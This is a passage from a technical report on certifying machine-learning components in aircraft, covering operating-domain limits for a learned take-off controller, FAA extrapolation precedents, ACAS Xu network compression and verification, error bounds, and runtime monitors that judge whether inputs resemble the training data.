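If the limit refers to pressure altitude, the model would be allowed to act at Furnace Creek on the low-pressure day, although that runway is below sea level. On the high-pressure day, it would not be allowed to act at any airport lower than about 720 ft, including ordinary coastal airports. The constituent's own limit of −1,300 ft would no longer include Bar Yehuda on that day. Engineers usually draw flight envelopes in pressure altitude, so a reader could easily interpret the limits this way.

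The limit could also be set by runway elevation, which is fixed, can be looked up before departure, and matches the cause of the gap, since the recordings came from particular airports. But if the model's input is pressure altitude, the developer should also count the data in pressure altitude, and recordings from coastal airports on high-pressure days may then justify a limit somewhat below 0 ft. A limit is usable only if the developer counted the data in the same parameter that the aircraft will check, and even then it may omit something that matters, such as air temperature.

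### Operating limits on conventional aircraft

Manufacturers have long had to state the conditions in which an aircraft may operate. In the United States, section 25.1527 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Ambient air temperature and operating altitude*, requires them to establish the extremes of temperature and altitude for a large aeroplane, "as limited by flight, structural, powerplant, functional, or equipment characteristics". The rule ties these limits to what the aircraft can withstand and do, and does not mention testing, so it is a weaker precedent than it may seem for limiting a model to its data.

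Section 25.1533 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) is a much closer parallel. It limits take-off weight, and factors such as altitude, temperature, wind and runway slope, to the extremes at which the manufacturer shows compliance with the rules. An aeroplane might be able to take off safely at a higher weight, but it is not permitted to, because the manufacturer has not shown compliance at that weight. The wording on extremes was the same in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026. For many small aeroplanes, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) likewise set the air temperature limit at the highest temperature for which the manufacturer showed that the engine cooling complied.

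However, manufacturers can sometimes show compliance without flying a test at the exact condition. The FAA has let them calculate take-off and landing distances for airports where they never tested, and its practice over the years is directly relevant to how far beyond its data a model may be used.

With piston-engined airliners, manufacturers tested at one airport and calculated the distances for elevations from sea level to 8,000 ft. When turbine aircraft arrived, the FAA allowed less of this. The surrounding air had a larger effect on their engines, and they had swept wings and other features whose effect on performance nobody had yet established accurately enough. By the time of the FAA's *Extrapolation of Takeoff and Landing Distance Data Over a Range of Altitude* (1964), manufacturers had tested some of their calculation methods at high airports, and the agency widened the range again:

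| Calculation method | Permitted reach below the test airport | Permitted reach above it | Extra distance for each further 1,000 ft above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven by tests at high altitude | 3,000 ft | 6,000 ft | 2% |
| Unproven | 2,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 5% |

The agency later dropped these fixed ranges after further experience. The FAA's *Proposed Revisions to Advisory Circular 25-7A* (2001) calls the added distance an "arbitrary" penalty and says an extrapolation's accuracy depends mainly on how well the manufacturer has modelled the engines, because the aircraft's basic aerodynamics change little with altitude. Under the FAA's current *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (2018), a manufacturer with verified engine data may extend the results from one airport to higher and lower ones throughout the operating envelope. The engine data themselves may typically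 be extrapolated only 3,000 ft above the highest altitude at which the manufacturer evaluated them.

So the precedent supports a rule in which how far a system may operate beyond its tests depends on how well engineers have checked the method of extrapolation. Even the 1964 limit for unproven methods allowed some extrapolation. A manufacturer could have tested at a sea-level runway and calculated distances for one at −1,300 ft. This rule still favours restricting a learned model, because in 1964 the FAA expected even an unproven method to use "theoretically sound calculation procedures", and a network's output below sea level doesn't come from such a procedure.

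A take-off distance is also easier to extrapolate than a controller's behaviour. For approval at high airports, the FAA asks manufacturers to consider separately whether equipment such as the autopilot and the automatic landing system is sensitive to airport altitude. Good aerodynamic calculations for a runway therefore do not show whether a controller will work there.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Performance data* requires figures for small aeroplanes at airports from sea level to 10,000 ft. A manufacturer can meet that requirement without measuring anything below sea level, which may be another reason data from below sea level are scarce.

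### A restriction gives up some usefulness

Restricting the model to 0 ft and above removes 8 per cent of the constituent's altitude range and affects very few airfields. One of them is Schiphol, at −11 ft, where the model, under a literal reading of the limit, would not be allowed to start a take-off even though recordings from there are plentiful. The developer can avoid this by basing the limit on the data instead of choosing a round number. If the data include enough take-offs from Schiphol, a limit at a runway elevation of −11 ft is as well supported as one at 0 ft.

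The learned model is worth putting on the aircraft only if it does something better than a conventional function within its region, such as saving fuel or memory, and if the conventional function is cheaper to provide for a small region than for the whole domain. Otherwise, the manufacturer could use the conventional function everywhere and avoid developing and certifying two functions. A conventional function that can handle take-offs below sea level can presumably handle the others too.

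ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones and air taxis, meets both conditions. The original version looks up the right manoeuvre in stored tables that take up about 4 gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft computer. Pagetti (2023) reports that replacing the tables with neural networks reduces this to about 3 megabytes. The networks do not reproduce the tables perfectly, so the design keeps a conventional backup for the situations where they differ.

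*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* describes how to find those situations. The system's designers divided the possible positions and headings of the two aircraft into 304,000 small boxes and checked each box for any instruction that a network could give but the tables would not. For boxes that failed the check, the system stores the relevant extract of the tables and uses it instead of the network. The list of failed boxes for one of the team's own networks takes up about 4 kilobytes, or roughly 170 boxes at 24 bytes each, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the total. For an earlier set of networks, the list took up 974 kilobytes, or about 13 per cent of the boxes. How many situations a restriction excludes therefore depends heavily on the quality of the model.

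The study covered only horizontal manoeuvres, with each aircraft at one fixed speed. The tables contain an accepted answer for every situation, so the designers could compare the network with them everywhere and exclude only the boxes where it failed. A take-off developer with missing data has no such answers for the gap and has to exclude all of it, including any parts where the model would have done well.

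The loss is most serious when the gap contains the conditions in which a learned controller would help most. Restricting Fabisch and colleagues' learned spacecraft controller to normal flaps would have left descents with slow flaps to the conventional controller, which performed worse in them. But Fabisch and colleagues learned this only by testing slow flaps, and when they tested other starting attitudes, the conventional controller did better. Before such tests, a designer has to compare an untested model with a conventional function whose performance in the gap may also be uncertain. Restriction is the better choice only where the designer has more reason to trust the conventional function than the model.

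### A restriction adds a boundary inside the system

The full constituent domain has no boundary at sea level, but restricting the model creates one. In this example, the boundary runs along every coastal runway. An aircraft taking off from such a runway starts at a corner of the model's domain, at Mach 0 and 0 ft, and follows the edge until it leaves the ground. If the measured altitude is 10 ft too low, the aircraft appears to be in the strip. If the measurement fluctuates by a few feet, the aircraft appears to enter and leave the strip repeatedly.

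An aircraft that takes off from below sea level crosses the boundary during the climb. An aircraft departing Schiphol crosses it about a second after leaving the ground, which is a bad time to switch from one function to another. One departing Bar Yehuda and climbing at 2,000 ft per minute crosses it after about 37 seconds.

Designers can avoid these crossings by applying the limit to runway elevation. The constituent then selects either the model or the conventional function before take-off and does not switch during it. The conventional function has to fly the whole take-off from Bar Yehuda, including the part above sea level that the model could have handled, but there is no handover in the air.

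Restriction also turns ordinary points just inside the limit, such as those at sea level, into edge cases. Kaakai and colleagues require correct behaviour at edge cases and feasible corner cases, but if the data start at exactly 0 ft, the model has examples on only one side of the sea-level points.

Flight testing follows a better practice, which is to set the limit inside the tested range. A manufacturer that wants approval for take-offs and landings in tailwinds above 10 knots has to demonstrate the aircraft's handling at 150 per cent of the proposed limit, according to the FAA. For a limit of 15 knots, that means an average test wind of 22.5 knots. The agency's reasons are that wind varies and that a reported wind is an average and may be out of date. Measured altitude has errors too, so a developer could likewise set the model's limit some way inside the region that the data cover, which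 would make the permitted region a little smaller still.

Wind and icing can change during a flight, so nobody can know before takeoff whether the aircraft will stay within a limit. The FAA already has a rule for this situation. *Supercooled large drop icing conditions* (2022) covers liquid drops colder than 0 °C that freeze when they hit the aircraft, as in freezing rain. It applies to aeroplanes under 60,000 pounds, and to heavier ones if forces on the control surfaces feed back to the pilot's controls. A manufacturer may seek approval for all of these conditions, a portion that it selects, or none. If it selects a portion, the aeroplane must have a means of detecting that it has gone beyond that portion, and then be able to fly safely while it leaves all icing conditions.

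This is the closest precedent for restricting a model, because it lets the applicant choose a smaller domain and makes detection a condition of that choice. It also shows that a restriction does not remove all the work outside the boundary. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Research Needs for Appendix O Supercooled Large Drop Icing* points out that a manufacturer that excludes supercooled large drop icing still has to assess the ice that would form, because the aeroplane may meet these conditions by accident and must get out safely. Similarly, a gust can carry an aircraft with a learned controller past the controller's wind limit before the other function takes over, and the developer has to show that the aircraft stays safe in the meantime. Evidence for that has to come from just outside the limit, where the developer may have few data.

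## The case for keeping the full domain by filling the gap or proving behaviour across it

In the standard atmosphere, air at −1,300 ft is only about 4 per cent denser than air at sea level. A developer who wants the take-off model to cover the whole constituent domain can fairly ask why such a small difference should rule out a runway. With h as the altitude in feet, the density relative to sea level is

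density ratio = (1 − 0.0000068756 × h)^4.256

This gives a density relative to sea level of 1.039 at −1,300 ft and 0.63 at 15,000 ft. Good data from sea level to 15,000 ft therefore already cover a 37 per cent change in density, and the excluded strip adds only about a tenth of that.

The weather strengthens the argument. At standard pressure, air at a sea-level runway on a 4 °C day is as dense as standard air at −1,300 ft, so an ordinary winter at a coastal airport includes many take-offs in air that dense. On a 35 °C afternoon at Bar Yehuda, the air is about 2 per cent less dense than standard sea-level air. If density is what matters to the aircraft, the recordings already cover most of the conditions in the strip.

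People who argue this way would respond to a gap in the data by getting evidence. They would restrict the model only if that evidence was unfavourable or cost too much to get, because a restriction may remove a function that works. It would have done so with the learned spacecraft controller when the flaps were slow.

### Making the model follow the physics

A network's output may not change in proportion to the 4 per cent difference in air density. If altitude is one of the inputs, −1,300 ft is lower than any value in the training data. The extra term of 0.1 degrees per metre in the earlier example would put the command off by about 40 degrees at that altitude. The density argument applies to a network only if the developer has built it to follow the physics or has checked that it does.

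A developer can build the physics in by choosing different inputs. The lift of a wing and the turning effect of a control surface depend on dynamic pressure, which is half the air density times the square of the true airspeed. If the model receives dynamic pressure instead of altitude, a take-off at 140 knots from −1,300 ft produces the same input as one at about 143 knots from sea level, and the recordings contain many such sea-level take-offs.

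This doesn't close the whole gap. At Mach 0.4, the dynamic pressure is 4.8 per cent higher at −1,300 ft than at sea level, so that corner of the domain stays outside the data. Engine thrust depends on air pressure and temperature separately, and standard pressure at −1,300 ft is about 1,062 hPa, which almost never occurs at coastal airports. A model that also controls the engines would still have to extrapolate in pressure.

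Another way to keep the full domain is to compute the command with a conventional formula and have the network add only a correction, which ordinary code keeps within a fixed limit. If the formula's error below sea level is at most 0.5 degrees and the correction can't exceed 1 degree, the total error there can't exceed 1.5 degrees, whatever the network outputs. The drawback is that the limit also applies where data are plentiful and a larger correction might be useful. A restricted design would use the same formula as its fallback, but this design doesn't have to switch to it at sea level.

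### Flying or simulating the missing cases

Once the developer knows which conditions are missing, the most direct way to fill the gap is to fly in them. At ten take-offs a day, an aircraft sent to Bar Yehuda could make the 299 needed for a 1 per cent bound in a month.

However, those take-offs would not be independent trials, and test flights cannot practically demonstrate much lower failure rates. In an example safety analysis by Durand and colleagues, a runway detector is allowed to fail at most once in 10,000 approaches. Showing this by flight alone would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Targeted flights are therefore useful for supplying training examples and checking a physical model, but they are a poor way to prove that failures are very rare.

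Some domains are small enough for training data to cover completely. Durand and colleagues worked at Xwing, whose cargo airline flew to 65 airports. They proposed training the detector on every runway at those airports and at the alternates used for diversions, which they call "healthy" overfitting. These runways made up 80 per cent of their development data, and the rest came from other runways to help the model generalise. The developer of a take-off controller could do much the same for airfields below sea level, because there are so few.

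Simulation suits conditions that are dangerous or hard to arrange. Xwing's 5,000 synthetic images, 14 per cent of the total, show conditions such as the sun in the camera's view and the aircraft in a dangerous position. Durand and colleagues want flight tests to validate any simulator that produces such data. They sensibly kept synthetic images out of the final test set, which consisted of 3,488 real images from nine flights. But nine ordinary flights are unlikely to include the dangerous positions, so the test probably can't show whether the model learned to handle them from the synthetic images.

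They used a simulator again to estimate how often the detector fails. An algorithm chose simulated approaches one at a time, favouring those likely to reveal most about where failures begin, and mapped failures by distance from the runway and angle of descent. They stopped it early, after 33 rounds, to illustrate what a developer should do when a model misses its target. The estimated failure rate was 0.58 per cent, above the permitted 0.01 per cent.

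Durand and colleagues suggest that a developer can use the map either to restrict the detector to within 2 nautical miles of the runway or to improve the model in the regions where it fails. They also suggest flying some of the points that the algorithm picked, to check the simulator's results.

How far to trust a simulator depends on which conditions the training data lack. A simulator can be expected to get the change in air density below sea level right, because the physics is well understood, but not the wind behind a particular building.

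### Simulator-trained models in the real world

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel wanted a network that detects airport signs while an aircraft taxis. They found no public collection of these signs, so they relied mainly on synthetic images. A script moved a virtual camera around four airports in the FlightGear simulator and labelled about 30 images a minute, and the final set had 500. To check against real images, they labelled about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube.

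The network had to detect at least 95 per cent of signs. It detected more than 99 per cent in the synthetic and real test images combined, but Dmitriev and colleagues give no separate score for the real ones. Even a perfect score on 50 real images would not have shown that the network met this requirement, because the formula used earlier for zero failures gives an upper bound of 5.8 per cent on the miss rate, above the 5 per cent allowed. Dmitriev and colleagues say they wanted to demonstrate the method, not to test exhaustively. A failure of the component would also have only minor effects, because the pilot can still read the signs.

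Their network at first did worse on the test images than on the validation images. They traced this mostly to having too few training images for some conditions and to errors in the simulator set-up, which had put the boxes around the signs in slightly wrong places. A simulator can thus produce many examples that all contain the same mistake.

On real validation images, Xwing's detector scored 0.89 out of 1 for locating the runway and 0.99 for locating its corners. But its training images were mostly real, and Durand and colleagues don't report results without the synthetic ones, so it's unclear how much the synthetic images contributed. Vaidya and Keshavan's drone controller, which transferred from simulated quadrotors to a real one, is better evidence that simulation can be enough, at least in a laboratory.

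EASA's *Concept Paper* addresses whether training and verification data are correct, complete and representative, and it connects correctness with avoiding bias. Synthetic data can easily be complete, since a developer can generate images for every combination on the list. Their correctness depends on the simulator and its settings, as the misplaced boxes show. To make the data representative, the developer has to find out from another source how often each condition occurs in service. Dmitriev and colleagues add that certification practice did not prescribe any ratio of real to synthetic test data, so the developer has to justify one.

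### When a table already holds the right answers

ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system whose tables engineers have tried to replace with neural networks, is a much easier case. The system chooses among five instructions: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. Its tables list a score for each instruction at every combination of distance, angles, speeds and time on a fixed grid, and the system issues the instruction with the lowest score. A developer can therefore look up the right answer at any grid point without waiting for a rare encounter.

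This changes how the developer trains and tests the network. In the hybrid design in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, the designers trained the network and measured its accuracy on the whole table. They encouraged overfitting, which developers normally try to avoid, because the network only has to reproduce a known function.

Checking every grid point still leaves the space between the points, where real encounters happen. The 304,000 boxes mentioned earlier cover that space, because each has grid points at its corners. The network may act in a box B only if it meets this condition, and the stored table takes over elsewhere:

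instructions the network can give anywhere in B ⊆ instructions the table gives at the corners of B

In 87 per cent of the boxes, the table gives only one instruction, so the network has to match it. In the others, the network can give any of the instructions at the corners.

A box contains infinitely many points, so the designers could not test them all. They first used DeepPoly, which takes a whole box and computes a region guaranteed to contain every possible output of the network. If that region permits only acceptable instructions, the box passes. If it doesn't, the network may still be fine, because DeepPoly's region is larger than the true one. The designers then passed the undecided boxes to Reluplex and Planet, which are exact but slow solvers. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes for each network design, and the exact solvers took between 48 and 63 hours.

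Those times are for one fixed pair of speeds. The tables have 12 values for each aircraft's speed, which makes 11 × 11 = 121 pairs of intervals, so the full space has 121 times as many boxes. At the same rate, even the quickest of the exact checks would take about eight months on one computer. Spreading the work over many computers would help, but ACAS Xu has few inputs and small networks, and larger networks would be harder to check. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe the computation Reluplex needs as growing exponentially with network size.

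The hybrid design keeps the whole domain but still restricts the network because of a check of the model, not a shortage of data.

### What later checks of ACAS Xu found

Two papers from 2026 suggest that a developer who uses networks at all needs the hybrid, but they also raise doubts about using networks here. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks that researchers most often use as a reference with the tables at every relevant grid point. The networks matched the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of cases where the correct output was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of cases where it was a turn. Most grid points need no turn, so an average over all of them would hide the failures on turns, which matter most.

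Boniol and colleagues also examined ten properties that an earlier team had proposed as sensible behaviour and proved for some of the networks. Four of the ten fail on at least one of the original tables, so a network can be proved to satisfy a property that the table it imitates violates. Either the tables are wrong in those places or the properties are, and a developer can't determine which from the proof.

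The checks described so far take one instruction at a time, but an aircraft follows a series of them during an encounter, and each turn affects which situation comes next. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the complete loop of network and aircraft. They found the early networks unsafe even when they assumed perfect sensors, an immediate response to each instruction, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight. This shows that proofs about single outputs are not enough, though it doesn't count against the hybrid, because the prototype they analysed lacked the stored backup tables.

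Christensen and colleagues built hybrids for two simplified open-source counterparts of the system, HCAS for horizontal manoeuvres and VCAS for vertical ones. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored the right answer wherever a network was wrong.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
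| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system is always right at the grid points. Between them, it rounds the situation to the nearest grid point. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee for the continuous space to future work. The 2021 design had such a guarantee, but only for one pair of speeds.

Christensen and colleagues compare the sizes of their HCAS and VCAS hybrids with the 4 GiB that ACAS X needs. This exaggerates the saving, because their systems cover much less than the full one does. HCAS, for example, fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second. A fairer comparison is with a plain list of the instructions for the same grid. At one byte per grid point, the list would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Both lists are smaller than the hybrids, and both are right at every grid point without any network. Christensen and colleagues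 estimate that a more compact format would shrink the VCAS hybrid to about 20 MiB, but the list could also shrink to about 17 MiB, because storing one of nine possible instructions takes only half a byte.

Boniol and colleagues used no network and instead wrote each table as a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions that merges branches leading to the same answers. This reduced each table from 944 MB to less than 3 MB without changing any instruction. Part of the saving comes from dropping the costs, which would by itself reduce each table to about 94 MB. The system needs the costs to avoid several aircraft at once, so the diagrams work for only one intruder at a time.

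When the right answers are known everywhere, a developer can prove that a network reproduces them but may have little reason to use one. Compression by a network might be more useful for full-scale ACAS Xu tables, which would be far larger.

The take-off developer is in the opposite position and has a use for the network but no table of right answers below sea level. A conventional take-off function could supply those answers, because the developer can compute its command at any altitude. The network could then be only as good as the conventional function there. That may be acceptable if the aim is to avoid a handover at sea level, but it would be a poor choice if the developer wanted the network because it performs better.

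### What a statistical bound assumes

Without a table, a developer may turn to learning theory, which offers bounds on how badly a model can do on new data. One of the simplest says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true failure rate ≤ failure rate in training + √[(ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2N]

Here N is the number of independent training examples and K is the number of different models that training could have produced. A larger K makes it more likely that training finds a model that fits the examples by luck.

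For a network, K, the number of possible settings, is enormous. A network with 10,000 adjustable numbers of 32 bits each has 2^320,000 possible settings, so ln K is about 222,000. With 100,000 training examples, the square root comes to 1.05, which limits the failure rate only to 105 per cent and is therefore useless. Theorists have found tighter bounds, but looseness remains a problem. EASA asks for measurable generalisation bounds in Issue 02 of its concept paper but, according to Christensen and colleagues, also acknowledges there that those from learning theory are usually too loose for large networks.

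Some alternatives use the size of a network's weights to predict generalisation. According to the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), some of these measures correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who picked the model with the better value might get the one that generalises worse.

A developer can avoid the large K by testing the finished model on data that played no part in training. In this way, 100,000 take-offs without a failure gave a bound of 0.003 per cent. EASA's Proposed Issue 03 has one objective for the bound before training and another for checking the trained model. Christensen and colleagues think their exhaustive check meets the second objective but don't claim that it solves the problem of the bound before training.

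These bounds all assume that operating conditions follow the same distribution as the data, so they stop applying when the operator opens a base at a low-lying airfield. More data from the old airports would tighten the bounds but would not make them apply to the new base.

### Bounding the error by how fast it can change

A different kind of bound does reach into the gap, because it rests on an assumption about smoothness and not about how often conditions occur. Take a point in the gap and the nearest point with data, a distance d away. Suppose the model's error at the data point is at most ε. Between the two points, the correct command changes by at most L₁ per unit of distance, and the model's command by at most L₂. In the worst case they move in opposite directions, and the error in the gap is then

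error ≤ ε + (L₁ + L₂) · d

Suppose ε is 0.1 degrees, L₁ is 0.5 degrees per 1,000 ft and L₂ is 2 degrees per 1,000 ft. The data end at sea level.

| Place | Distance below the data | Error at most |
|---|---|---|
| Schiphol | 11 ft | 0.13° |
| Furnace Creek | 210 ft | 0.63° |
| Bar Yehuda | 1,240 ft | 3.20° |
| Bottom of the constituent domain | 1,300 ft | 3.35° |

If the aircraft can tolerate an error of 1 degree, the bound justifies using the model down to −360 ft, which would include Schiphol and Furnace Creek but not Bar Yehuda. The result resembles the FAA's 1964 limits on extrapolating take-off distances. It also suggests that a compromise is possible between restricting the model and keeping the full domain.

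The network contributes 2.6 of the 3.35 degrees. The developer can reduce this share because L₂ is a property of the network, which the developer has on file. Keeping the weights small during training can limit how steeply the output changes, and verification programs can compute an upper limit on that steepness. Reducing L₂ to 0.5 degrees per 1,000 ft would keep the error at −1,300 ft to at most 1.4 degrees.

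The correct command's rate of change, L₁, is harder to know because it depends on how the aircraft behaves below sea level, where nobody has recorded it. A bound requires an upper limit on L₁, but recordings from above sea level give only a lower limit. If the steepest change between two of them is 0.4 degrees per 1,000 ft, then L₁ is at least that large above sea level, but it could be larger between the recordings or at lower altitudes.

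Physics can sometimes provide a ceiling on how quickly the command changes with altitude. Density changes by about 3 per cent per 1,000 ft near sea level, so a command of 10 degrees that varies inversely with density changes by about 0.3 degrees per 1,000 ft. This gives the developer a number to defend instead of a general impression that the air is much the same. Kaakai and colleagues don't consider this option and restrict the model as soon as the data run out.

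Many other gaps have no such limit on how fast the correct command can change. A wing that stalls loses lift abruptly, and ice or a jammed control surface can suddenly change the correct command by a large amount. Even a function that engineers know completely may be far from smooth. In the ACAS Xu tables, costs rise quickly from 0 to 15,000 when the other aircraft comes within 5,000 ft. With such high rates of change, the bound would be correct but useful only very close to the data.

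Two details can also make the bound look better than it is. The error ε has to be the largest error near the edge of the data, while developers usually report an average. And d equals the difference in altitude only if the nearest recording matches in every other relevant condition. If the only take-offs recorded at sea level were in light wind, a take-off from Furnace Creek in a strong crosswind is further from the data than the 210 ft difference in altitude, and the developer needs rates of change for wind as well as for altitude.

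Finally, the bound applies to a single command. During a take-off the controller issues many commands a second, and each depends on how the aircraft responded to earlier ones. Feedback may correct a 1-degree error or make it grow, so the developer still has to show that the aircraft remains stable with errors of that size.

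## The case for letting a monitor decide in flight when the model may act

A limit at sea level keeps the take-off model from acting at Bar Yehuda even on a hot afternoon, when the air there is no denser than in many of the recordings. People who favour runtime monitoring consider such a fixed limit too coarse. They want a function on the aircraft to check, moment by moment, whether conditions resemble the training data, and to switch away from the model only when they don't.

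The idea is older than its use with learned models. In a simplex architecture, a decision block watches a complicated controller and can switch to a simpler one that performs less well but is easier to assure. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes an adaptation of this design in which the complicated controller is a neural network.

A restricted model needs a monitor too, because something has to keep excluded inputs away from it. In its guidance, EASA asks for monitoring of both the range and the distribution of the inputs. The disagreement is about whether engineers should set the boundary in advance, as a list of ranges that anyone can read, or an onboard calculation should set it by comparing each input with the training data.

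### Declared parameters and distance from the data

The simplest monitor reads a declared parameter, such as altitude, from a sensor and compares it with the permitted range. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) that most monitors of this type apply fixed rules, which engineers can verify and certify.

A distribution monitor starts from the training data instead. For a camera, the developer can compute the average brightness of each training image, fit a curve to how often each value occurs, and set cut-offs where there are too few images to rely on. In flight, the monitor raises an alarm when an image's brightness falls beyond a cut-off.

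Checking one property at a time misses unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance deals with this by taking account of how the properties vary together. For two properties x and y, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and with correlation ρ between them:

distance² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose brightness and saturation have a correlation of 0.9. An image 2 standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 2.1. An image 2 standard deviations above average in brightness and 2 below in saturation has a distance of 8.9, although neither value is rarer on its own. A cut-off of 4 would reject only the second image.

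A more flexible method is to train another network to estimate how probable an input is, given the training data. Because that network is also learned, its developer has to show that it works on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

Some monitors examine the model's internal signals or its confidence. Dario and colleagues put these monitors in a separate category, because an odd internal signal may come from an unusual input or from the model's mishandling of an ordinary one.

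### What the monitors miss

A monitor can compare a condition with a limit only if the aircraft measures that condition. Few aircraft measure the wind a few hundred metres ahead, the ice on the tail or the grip of a wet runway. A distribution monitor may still detect such a condition through its effects. For example, ice changes how the aircraft responds to commands, and a monitor that tracks recent motion could detect the change, but only after it has happened.

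Dario and colleagues compared three types of monitor on a runway detector. They trained the detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against a permitted approach cone. It couldn't check weather or lighting, because the data set doesn't record them. The second compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the grey levels are) and amount of edge detail with those of the training images. The third examined signals from the last layer of the detector's network.

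The detector made an error on 20.2 per cent of the images. These percentages follow from the published results:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal signals | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

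Each of the first two monitors did little better than rejecting a fifth of the images at random. All three together caught almost half of the errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement one another. But the monitors also rejected so many good results that the remaining results were only slightly more reliable than before. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability is too low for safety-critical use.

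The position monitor made no measurement errors in this test. It rejected good results because the detector often worked outside the approach cone. A false alarm can mean rejecting an input that was inside the domain, or rejecting one that the model would have handled correctly. A monitor that raises no false alarms of the first kind may still raise many of the second.

In another experiment, Dario and colleagues added blur, fog, glare and noise to the images. The position monitor can't detect these effects, because the aircraft's position and attitude stay the same. The image-property monitor rejected every image with medium noise, but caught only 16 per cent of the errors on images with medium frosted blur. In the heaviest fog, the detector was still right on 71 per cent of the images, but the image-property monitor rejected 94 per cent of the images the detector got right.

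Better tuning may not solve this. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common detectors wrongly treat a model's uncertainty, or an input's distance in the model's internal features, as evidence that the input is outside the training data. They find that estimating the density of the data directly also has fundamental limits.

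A monitor can instead test whether a change in conditions makes the system perform worse. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021), standard detectors raised alarms when the arrangement of obstacles changed in a way that didn't matter for the robot's task. A detector based on the robot's performance raised such alarms only 0.1 per cent of the time. Such a detector needs a measure of performance, though, and for a take-off that may become available only once the take-off has gone wrong.

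### A person detector flown over an airfield

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes flight tests of the person detector mentioned earlier, with its limits of 20 to 50 metres, 10 metres per second and 10 degrees of tilt. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) flew it at Cochstedt in October 2022. The detector was a small neural network on the drone's own computer that could process up to 15 images a second. It was trained on a public collection of aerial images and on data from earlier flights.

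The drone, a hexacopter, flew the same route twelve times over two mock landing pads and a group of containers. Mannequins stood in for people so that the drone flew over no one. Between flights the team varied the height from 10 to 80 metres, the speed from 5 to 15 metres per second and the camera angle from vertical to 45 degrees forward or backward. Six of the twelve flight plans broke at least one of the detector's limits.

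One set of monitors checked height, speed, camera angle and position inside a virtual fence. The software calculated height above ground by subtracting the ground elevation on a terrain map from the satellite-derived altitude. Another monitor computed the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image. A safety switch combined the two results and labelled each detection as trustworthy or not on the operator's video stream.

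The flights produced 6,993 images. The team picked 587 at random and drew boxes by hand around the 684 people in them. A detection counted as correct if its box and the hand-drawn box overlapped by at least half of their combined area.

| | All labelled images | Images inside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of detections that were correct) | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Recall (share of people detected) | 0.51 | 0.87 |

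The detector was clearly much worse outside its limits, so the limits had some value. However, the team computed these scores after the flights by leaving out the images that broke a limit. The monitor was not connected to the autopilot and never stopped a landing. The size of the improvement also depends on the flight plans, half of which were meant to break the limits. In ordinary service, most images would fall within the limits, and removing the rest would raise the average much less.

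At a recall of 0.87, the detector still missed about one person in eight in images the monitor would accept. Torens and colleagues point out that a hovering drone can take several images. This helps if the misses are independent, but someone who blends into the concrete in one image will probably do so in the next.

The last flight tested the other monitor. The team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens and flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera vertical, so every declared parameter was within its limits. Brightness, saturation and entropy were almost the same as on the other flights. The edge measure, the share of pixels where brightness changes sharply, was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it.

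Any cut-off between those two values would have separated the taped images from the rest, while a check of altitude and speed would have let them all through. This is the study's best evidence for adding a distribution monitor, but it comes from one severe fault, and Torens and colleagues claim only that detecting blur this way might be feasible. In Dario and colleagues' experiment, a monitor modelled on this one failed to detect the frosted blur.

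All the flights took place in good daylight. In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta (2025) describe continuing work that adds rain, snow, fog and changing daylight, so far in a simulator. They use a single formal description of the domain both to generate test scenarios and to build the monitor. This keeps the two consistent, but a condition missing from the description will be missing from both.

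### Switching between two controllers in simulated caves

In the DLR tests, the monitor checked a detector. In *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments*, Ward, Paral and colleagues (2025) used a monitor to choose between two controllers. They tested it only in simulation, where a quadrotor had to fly to a goal more than 25 metres away without hitting anything and stay there for 3 seconds.

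At each step, the learned controller draws 1,024 candidate command sequences from a learned distribution that depends on the goal and the nearby obstacles. It simulates where each sequence would take the drone, then averages them, giving more weight to the better ones. The safety controller plans the whole route through a chain of obstacle-free spheres and then follows it. A third controller, included for comparison, works like the learned one but draws its candidates from a plain bell-shaped distribution.

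The monitor compresses a description of the space around the drone, 6 metres on each side, to 128 numbers. A learned density estimates how likely those numbers are, given the caves in the training data. If this estimate falls below a threshold, the safety controller takes over.
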